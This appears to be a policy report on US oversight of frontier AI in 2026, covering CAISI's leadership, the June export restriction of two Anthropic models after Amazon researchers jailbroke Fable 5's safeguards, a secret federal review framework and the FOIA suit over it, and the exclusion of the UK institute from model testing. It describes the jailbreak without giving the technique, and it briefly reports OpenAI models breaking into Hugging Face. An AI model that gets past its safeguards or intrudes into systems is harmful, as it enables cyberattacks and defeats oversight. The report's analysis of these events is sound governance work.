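The center lost two directors in 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him in April after four days, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) covered the reversal on April 23 in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

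His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna wrote in one part of his letter that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him.

A permanent director might not have prevented the halt, since Fall was in charge when it happened. But someone with a secure position would have been better placed to argue against it, or at least explain it to a committee. Burns's removal after four days may also have shown his successors that they could lose the job quickly.

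The White House was reportedly already helping to run the center before the halt. In the report that Reuters relayed in October, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months earlier. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to the same two men, one of whom reportedly told the center to stop publishing.

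Critics think the findings should come from people with some distance from politics. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

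Some evidence supports the defenders' argument that the center needs to be closer to power. Transformer reported that the center had little influence over major decisions about American models that summer, including the June restriction of two Anthropic models, because nobody had to listen to it. Reporting to the president's advisers might give it more influence.

But the move could increase influence over the president while reducing candor toward Congress. The two don't have to conflict. Ministers moved the UK institute to the center of government in July 2026, and it has kept publishing named results, including some that embarrassed both a developer and the institute itself. So the instruction to stop publishing explains the American silence, which closeness to political leaders alone would not. The White House has not yet publicly defended that instruction in any detail. ABC News reported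 that the White House did not respond to the specific questions the Associated Press asked about the center in November.

In late June, a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center's existing duties into statute, raise its funding to $20 million, and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argued that this would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center. The bill would not necessarily get the center's reports published, because even a permanent, well-funded center could be ordered to keep its findings internal. Congress would also have to require the center by law to publish its findings or report them to congressional committees.

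## The June 2026 restriction of two Anthropic models on undisclosed evidence

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US center to stop publishing. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and both models went offline worldwide. The department lifted the order on June 30 but has not published the evidence behind it. Members of Congress have had to judge the order from company statements, leaks and one official's testimony.

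### Three days from release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It provided Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defense. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore reach hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

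On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered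 foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

That weekend David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) shows that Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), that the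 company had never refused to fix anything. Emails and call records could probably settle most of this without revealing anything about the jailbreak.

### The reasons in the order

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Officials often send such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The public learned of the letter's contents through leaks.

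Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that he didn't say which military uses he meant. His order also cut off citizens of allied countries.

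Lutnick's stated reason is compatible with the jailbreak, since a way past the safeguards is more dangerous if a hostile intelligence service might use it. But a jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't obviously explain why he restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Officials may have had a separate concern about Mythos 5, or they may have written a broader order than their evidence supported.

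The legal basis was also doubtful. People who use Fable 5 over the internet exchange text with it but never receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review called it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as an export. An expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this power, which covers emerging technologies, so legislators had no earlier case for comparison.

### Who had tested the models

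The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. If the times Axios reported are right, the NSA had less than a day for the check, which is long enough to repeat a known attack but probably not to find out how much an attacker could do with it.

The US center's role is less clear. Anthropic said that the US government had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but didn't name the center. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Axios' source said only that the government knew about the release and did not object. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones. So the center probably tested the model before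 the restriction ended, but there is no public evidence that it examined Amazon's finding before the order.

| Who examined the safeguards or the jailbreak | Reported conclusion | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | They found a way past Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic and press reports |
| The NSA | Users could strip away the safeguards | eWeek |
| The US center | Old and new safeguards were both extremely strong | Anthropic |
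| The UK institute, private testers and others | No jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities | Anthropic |
| Katie Moussouris, a security executive | The government overreacted to Amazon's report | Moussouris, speaking to Axios |

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said the assessment was done elsewhere in the department and pointed to the center, according to S&P Global (2026).

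His answer suggests that the center's work supported the order. But the only opinion from the center that has become public is favorable to Anthropic, and Anthropic reported it. Both accounts could be accurate, because very strong safeguards can still have a gap. The center's own assessment might clear this up, but the center had reportedly already been told to stop publishing.

### How serious the jailbreak was

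Fox Business reported that administration officials believed the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had repeated the work in Amazon's report with less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that they could do the same things.

Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Their signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Moussouris was the only outside expert known to have had access to the report, according to thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

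Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated was not very dangerous. It doesn't fully address the officials' concern, though, because someone who gets past a safeguard for a minor task may be able to do the same for a serious one. To find out, testers would have to try the jailbreak on tasks that only a model as capable as Mythos can do. Suppose the NSA tried it on 50 of them. The officials' public statements would be consistent with the jailbreak working on 40, which would make shutting the model down within a day look sensible, or on none, which would make an 18-day restriction look excessive.

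### What the government got before it lifted the order

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" (the chance that the model would reach the wrong users) and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, again citing an evaluation of diversion risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. He gave no details of either evaluation.

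As one concession, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks promptly, but it did not promise to report anything to Congress.

Legislators can't tell which concession ended the restriction. If it was the filter, the restriction looks like a safety measure that worked, but if it was the promises, officials used an export rule to get cooperation that the president's June executive order describes as voluntary. Kessler gave some support to the second reading when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in the executive order.

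### What members of Congress asked

On June 16 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said he had not been briefed on the reasoning behind the restriction and would withhold judgment. Rounds chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, so he would have been a natural choice for an early briefing on a cyber threat. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had not seen a full justification either, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026).

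Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and say who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified session. Duncan (2026) reported that day that the government had still given no official explanation.

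On August 3, five weeks after the controls ended, five Democrats in the US Senate wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials. Their nine questions show how much they still didn't know:

- **Standards.** They asked what makes a model risky enough to restrict, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability.
- **Legal authority.** They asked which laws allow the government to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States, or to press a company informally to change its model.
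- **Responsible officials.** They asked which agencies evaluate the risk and who makes the decision.
- **Contesting the evidence.** They asked what notice a company gets, how it can submit technical evidence of its own, and whether it can appeal.

One of the five was Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Members of that committee routinely handle classified material, so a lack of clearance can't explain why he had to ask. He may have known more than the letter implies and wanted the answers made public.

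The senators asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The request was reasonable because officials could have put the technical details in the annex and still explained their standards and procedures openly. No reply to either letter appears to be public. Officials may have answered privately, but the senators would have had little reason to withhold an unclassified reply.

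Unlike the House members, the senators didn't ask in their August letter about the evaluations behind the June order. A complete answer to the letter could therefore have explained how officials would make such decisions in future without showing whether the June order was right.

Members may have been able to demand documents under the 2018 export control law, which Lutnick had relied on for the June order, but neither letter about Anthropic invoked it. In July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), invoked the law to require records from Kessler about advanced chips.

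### What a legislator would need to judge the order

To decide whether the order was proportionate, a legislator would have to weigh the danger against the order's drawbacks and compare the order with milder options.

The evidence about how dangerous the models are is the most secret. To judge the danger, a legislator would need Amazon's report, the NSA's check, the center's results, the same tests on competing models, and the government's threshold for concern. An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, but didn't say how anyone had measured that.

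Much of the harm from the suspension is public. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and organizations in allied countries lost a tool for cyber defense. The senators added that a Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though they didn't show that the suspension caused the rise.

Officials could have given Anthropic a few days to build the filter, or restricted Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 with its vetted partners. Whether they had good reason to skip these milder options depends on what happened in the disputed phone calls. The case for a formal order is much stronger if Anthropic refused to act. But if officials demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes without explaining why, they can't fairly say they had tried everything else. Other departments might have suggested the milder options in an interagency review, but Kessler said the order did not go through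 one and did not need to.

### Acting first and explaining later

The government's best reply is that an urgent risk may leave no time for explanation. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Attackers can keep trying while a model stays online, and publicity before a fix would help them. In *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety argued that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to break, the model could pose the kind of risk that leads governments to intervene in other technologies. Even thezvi, who denied there had been a jailbreak, thought the White House must be able to take a model offline and deserved some deference when it claimed an emergency.

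This is a strong argument for keeping the finding from the public on June 12, but it doesn't justify withholding the finding from Anthropic, which needed the details to fix the problem.

The case for secrecy is much weaker now that the restriction has ended. By Anthropic's account, the technique almost never works on Fable 5 any more. It might still work on other companies' models, and the NSA's methods may deserve protection for years. Those are good reasons to put some of the evidence in a classified annex or briefing, but they don't explain why officials can't say in public which agency tested the models, when they first contacted Anthropic, or what standard the company had to meet. Just Security suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. Officials could probably publish all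 of that without describing the technique.

At a hearing two weeks after the controls ended, Kessler still declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also called the restriction a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. If officials want to build standards on this case, Congress has more reason to see the evidence than it would for a one-off emergency.

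A court might have obtained the government's evidence. In a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, the government had to submit the record behind its decision. The judge called that record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a company that wanted access to the models, sued over the June order on June 23. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never tested the evidence.

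## The unpublished US review framework and the lawsuit for its records

A nonprofit's lawsuit for records about the review framework has got a little further than Legion LegalTech's lawsuit, which sought different records. The framework, an unpublished document of July 31, 2026, sets terms for voluntary government review of models before release. It isn't a test report, but without it a legislator can't easily tell which models the government wants to test, which officials see them, or what those officials have promised to keep secret.

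### What reporters have established

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline in Executive Order 14409. The White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people who heard about the briefings officials gave companies on August 4.

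According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or what counts as a national security risk. It excludes open models, and its text rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. So the government apparently wouldn't ask to review even a very capable American model if its developer planned to publish the weights.

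According to Mondaq, the order gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, down from 90 days in an earlier plan. During that period, few employees could use the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opened it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, which may bring in more expertise but also means no single agency has to answer to a congressional committee for the result.

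Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same version that the public gets, but there would be less time to fix any problems they found.

The trusted partners are organizations that get a model before the public does. In early August, it was unclear who they would be or whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

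### What the order classified and what the White House chose to withhold

The order classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities, and Axios reported that the threshold for a covered model is classified too. The order does not classify the framework itself or require officials to publish it. Policymakers had expected to see at least some details.

The White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. On August 4, officials told companies that they would not release the framework but would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons.

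In August, the White House described the framework as an unclassified document that it preferred to keep private. By the end of October, its lawyers were withholding the document under a FOIA exemption that applies only to properly classified records.

### Who has seen it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies then went over the framework with officials on August 4. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that only a few people had seen it five weeks later, and that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. There is no public sign that officials gave the text to any member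 of Congress.

Keeping the framework unpublished could undermine its own purpose, because a company that doesn't know the conditions has little reason to hand over an unreleased model. People in the industry told Semafor they worried that firms outside the briefings wouldn't opt in.

Demands for publication grew after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 9, more than two dozen organizations wrote to Trump and copied in the party leaders of both chambers. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions of the framework. They wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public, and "full access" for policymakers while Congress worked on AI legislation. The next day, CBS News reported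 that the White House still had not released the framework.

The signatories included the conservative-leaning R Street Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress. The two groups have made similar complaints. R Street's Adam Thierer told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary in name only.

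### What senators asked for in the autumn

Five Democratic senators had already asked on August 3 for an unclassified account of how officials restrict models. They also urged the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), but officials completed their framework without publishing it.

*Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that on September 24 Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to arrange formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers so that the council could better understand the threats. The request was not for the framework itself, but it suggests that at least one Republican senator doubted the existing arrangements were enough.

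Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal pressed harder, writing to the Treasury on September 28 about the secret testing arrangements and on October 5 to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and other officials. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the October letter. *共和党斥AI危险论* (李), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gave a fuller account.

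The senators based their account of the policy's changes on press reports. They said the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that Cairncross leads, drafted a mandatory scheme in May. The government would have assessed each frontier model for 60 days, a limited group of users would have tested it for another 75, and officials could have blocked a model that posed unacceptable risks. Executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the scheme became voluntary and narrower. Then Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI reportedly complained to Trump, and the testing window fell from 90 days to 30.

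Warren and Blumenthal asked for the drafts, records of meetings with the companies, and a 31-question survey that ONCD had reportedly sent to the industry, along with the replies. They also asked which capabilities and risks the government tests for, which benchmarks it uses, and what it does if a model fails. They wanted answers by October 19.

No answer to either letter appears to be public. Neither senator could compel one alone, because Republicans controlled the Senate and its committees.

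### From the request to the refusal

Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that monitors abuses of executive power, filed its FOIA request on August 7. It asked for the full text of the framework, the names of participating companies, and the legal authority for the program. It made matching requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration had launched in July to coordinate with the AI industry on software vulnerabilities. Anticipating a refusal, it also asked officials to release any parts they could separate from the secret ones and to list the rest in a Vaughn index.

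The group also requested faster handling, and agencies are supposed to decide on such requests within ten days. On September 1 it sued ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Commerce Department and the Treasury. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before deciding the whole case. One of the supporting declarations came from California state senator Josh Becker, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In the complaint, the group called the government's arrangements a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

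OSTP responded quickly with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Kratsios, who heads OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
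- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The new list no longer included a direct request for the names of companies taking part in reviews, though correspondence about trusted partners would probably reveal some of them.

ONCD replied for all four defendants on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*; Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had told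 Marcus that she expected to agree on a production schedule. Such a schedule usually commits an agency to decide by a certain date whether to release records, so officials may have kept to the agreement while releasing nothing.

Twelve weeks from request to index is fast by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reported that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request, and that the government's backlog had reached a record high. The lawsuit probably sped up the process, because a requester who doesn't sue normally has no right to a Vaughn index.

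### Reading the Vaughn index

The records in the index fall into three broad kinds. The descriptions below come from Bot Mutiny, which worked from the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
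| 28 communications to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 in total | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

A reader can learn a surprising amount from this without seeing any of the pages.

Forlini could not tell in early August whether companies had reviewed a finished document or a draft. The framework's date settles the question, because the version that officials treat as the framework already existed on July 31. The order called for the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use of the models, and nondisclosure. At seven pages, it has room for about a page on each, so it is unlikely to describe the government's tests in much technical detail.

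The draft order is dated nine days before Trump signed the final one. According to the index, it includes a discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Officials cited the draft as their record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The framework was finished more than two months after the draft, and GOLD EAGLE launched in July. If the search was thorough, the four defendants had no later document that set out the legal basis for either program.

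The draft might also help Warren and Blumenthal, who believe that officials had a mandatory scheme in May and weakened it under industry pressure. A draft from May 24 could show whether the scheme was still mandatory then, although it wouldn't show who had objected to it.

The most revealing records are the 28 communications, all emails except for one Commerce Department letter, that tell AI labs which partners may use a covered model before its release. Officials sent the earliest email on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The next day, news broke that OpenAI would limit its new models to trusted partners at the government's request.

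They sent the last one on September 17, more than two weeks after the lawsuit began. They sent more than two a week on average, which looks more like a routine process than an emergency measure left over from June. The average length is under two pages, so most are probably short lists with no technical analysis.

Officials said they withheld them because the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. This explanation suggests that a lab sends a list of customers to the White House, and that officials there or at Commerce send back the names they have cleared. Suppose Fennel, the invented company, submits 40 customers for early access to Fennel 3 and gets back 31 names. The index would contain one line for an email of perhaps two pages. A legislator could see that officials had made a decision, and roughly when, but not that they had turned down nine customers.

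The counts also can't show how many models or companies were involved. Twenty-eight communications could all concern one model with a growing list of partners, or they could concern ten models from four companies.

Nothing in the index matches the GOLD EAGLE terms that Protect Democracy requested. Perhaps nobody wrote terms for companies, or the Department of Homeland Security or the Pentagon holds them, since both helped launch the clearinghouse and neither is a defendant.

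### How strong the four exemptions look

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. Officials must justify each exemption for the particular record, and some fit much better than others.

**Exemption 1** protects records that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. The October letter claimed that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, information is top secret if its disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" and secret if it could cause "serious damage", so "grave damage" matches neither level.

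A bigger difficulty is that officials reviewed the framework in August with staff from at least five large companies, and an official defended its secrecy by arguing that unclassified things needn't be public. Officials could have classified it later, since the 2009 order allows them to classify a document even after someone requests it, if a senior official takes personal responsibility for the decision. But they would then have to explain why a document they had shared with company staff became dangerous afterwards. The emails raise a similar problem, because classified information can go only to cleared recipients over secure systems. Some lab employees hold clearances, so this isn't impossible.

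Judges give a lot of weight to officials' sworn statements about national security, so the government may win on this exemption even if its conduct looks inconsistent. The leaks to Axios won't help Protect Democracy much, because an anonymous disclosure generally doesn't count as an official one.

**Exemption 3** protects information that another statute requires or allows the government to keep secret. Officials relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects signs of cyber threats and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It's hard to see how the law covers a framework that the government wrote and showed to companies. A customer list is also a poor fit, unless it came with information about threats or defenses.

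Protect Democracy noted in August that parts of the act would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. Expiration probably wouldn't affect the listed records, because they all predate September 30 and the act continues to protect information shared before that date.

**Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from an outside source. This is the government's most convincing claim, because companies normally keep customer lists private and a rival could use one to poach customers. The claim is stronger for the customers' names than for the rest of an email, such as the date, the model, or any conditions that officials attached.

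**Exemption 5** protects internal government communications that a party suing an agency couldn't normally obtain. Officials invoked the presidential communications, deliberative process, and attorney-client privileges under it. The draft order clearly fits the exemption because it came before the decision and included a legal discussion.

The government has a much weaker case for withholding the framework. The deliberative privilege protects advice leading up to a decision, but officials described the framework as complete. They had also shown it to companies, which makes it hard to call an internal communication. Sharing it also weakens any claim of presidential privilege. That privilege can protect finished documents, but it is meant for advice to the president and loses force as a document circulates more widely. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected it for an unclassified presidential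 directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated the directive widely within the government.

ONCD also claimed that it could not reasonably separate anything for release. That is hard to believe about the framework, because the index already discloses its title and date. If the framework contains a sentence excluding open models, as Axios reported, releasing that sentence would hardly help an attacker. A judge who doubted the claim could read all seven pages in private in a few minutes.

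### Test results and Congress

Protect Democracy asked for rules, names and legal authority, so it could win on every point without receiving any test results. A request for results would face some of the same exemptions.

Exemption 1 would be the main obstacle for the cyber tests, because the order classifies the process that produces them. It would be a weaker ground for withholding the US center's unclassified evaluations. The 2015 act might protect a description of a vulnerability that a company had reported, but probably not a score. Exemption 4 could protect a company's description of its filter, but it applies poorly to the testers' scores. Under Exemption 5, officials could withhold a memo recommending what to do about a model, but they would have more trouble withholding the fact that the model solved 31 of 40 tasks, because courts usually separate facts from advice.

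Since FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress, officials would need some other basis for refusing a committee. The president can assert executive privilege over advice and deliberations, and a dispute over it can last for years. Classification mostly affects how members read a document. Officials can show it to them in a secure room because members, unlike their staff, don't need formal security clearances. Commercial confidentiality is an even weaker basis for refusal, since committees often receive business information on the understanding that they won't publish it.

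Warren and Blumenthal wrote as individual senators, however, and the executive branch treats individual members of Congress like any other requester. They seem to have received less than the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which sued and got a list of 30 records with dates and page counts. Neither the senators nor the executive branch has made public anything the senators received.

### What disclosure could harm

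The government has said disclosure would cause grave damage but has not publicly explained how. Some harms are plausible, though. A foreign intelligence service that wanted early access to a powerful hacking model could use the names of trusted partners to look for the least careful company, which might be easier to break into than OpenAI. The framework's storage and logging rules, if specific enough, could also show a thief where to look for weaknesses.

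Those are good reasons to keep the names and some security procedures from the public. They don't explain why officials would withhold the number of partners, the standard for choosing them, or the consequences if a model fails a test. Warren and Blumenthal asked about those consequences, and the answer would probably not help an attacker.

The risk that developers could build models just short of the definition of a covered model is a weak reason to keep that definition secret. Officials have shown the framework to leading developers, which are the companies best placed to do this. Smaller companies and legislators haven't seen it, and they can't do much to game the definition.

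How much secrecy is acceptable also depends on whether participation is really voluntary. If a company can decline without consequences, the framework resembles a private agreement, and the government has a fair claim to keep some of its terms confidential. But Mondaq warned that companies might feel they had to take part, because refusing could damage their reputations and attract national security scrutiny. The restriction on Anthropic's models in June showed them what officials could do. The index somewhat supports this view, since officials were deciding which customers could use a model before its release. If companies can't realistically refuse, the framework works much like a regulation, which governments normally have to publish.

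## When developers withheld models from the UK institute in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic released a model that the UK institute had not tested. About three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to make the institute wait for new models. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October. These events help test a common defense of secrecy, the claim that companies let the institute see unreleased models because it keeps quiet about them.

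### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The model had relaxed safeguards and only approved partners could use it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

The company did not explain why. Its launch post, quoted in Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more partners, including international ones. That hints at who was deciding, but it concerns using the model rather than testing it. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked the decision to the institute's findings about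 Mythos 5 that summer.

The Cabinet Office didn't explain the gap either. Its spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that the institute had missed Mythos 5.1, but told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. British officials were more worried than this suggests. They reportedly saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, and Ruberry described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

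### The White House request

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week.

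A senior US official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model" and that the companies were American. The aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

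The request probably explains the Mythos 5.1 decision too. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to restrict that model. That account fits the company's launch post, although nobody has published the request or its date. ONCD was also one of the two White House offices that asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

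The official's reason makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks, because agencies could use a head start to fix them. It is less convincing for a model about to go on general sale. Attackers can use that model from launch day, so making British testers wait mainly reduces the time they have to help fix the model.

It is also unclear how strict the policy was. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, which seems to contradict the claim about "every" new model. But the request was to let the US go first, so American testers may have finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough for the institute to test it before launch. If so, British testers could sometimes get a model before launch, but with less time to examine it.

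### What came back

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher relayed that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister.

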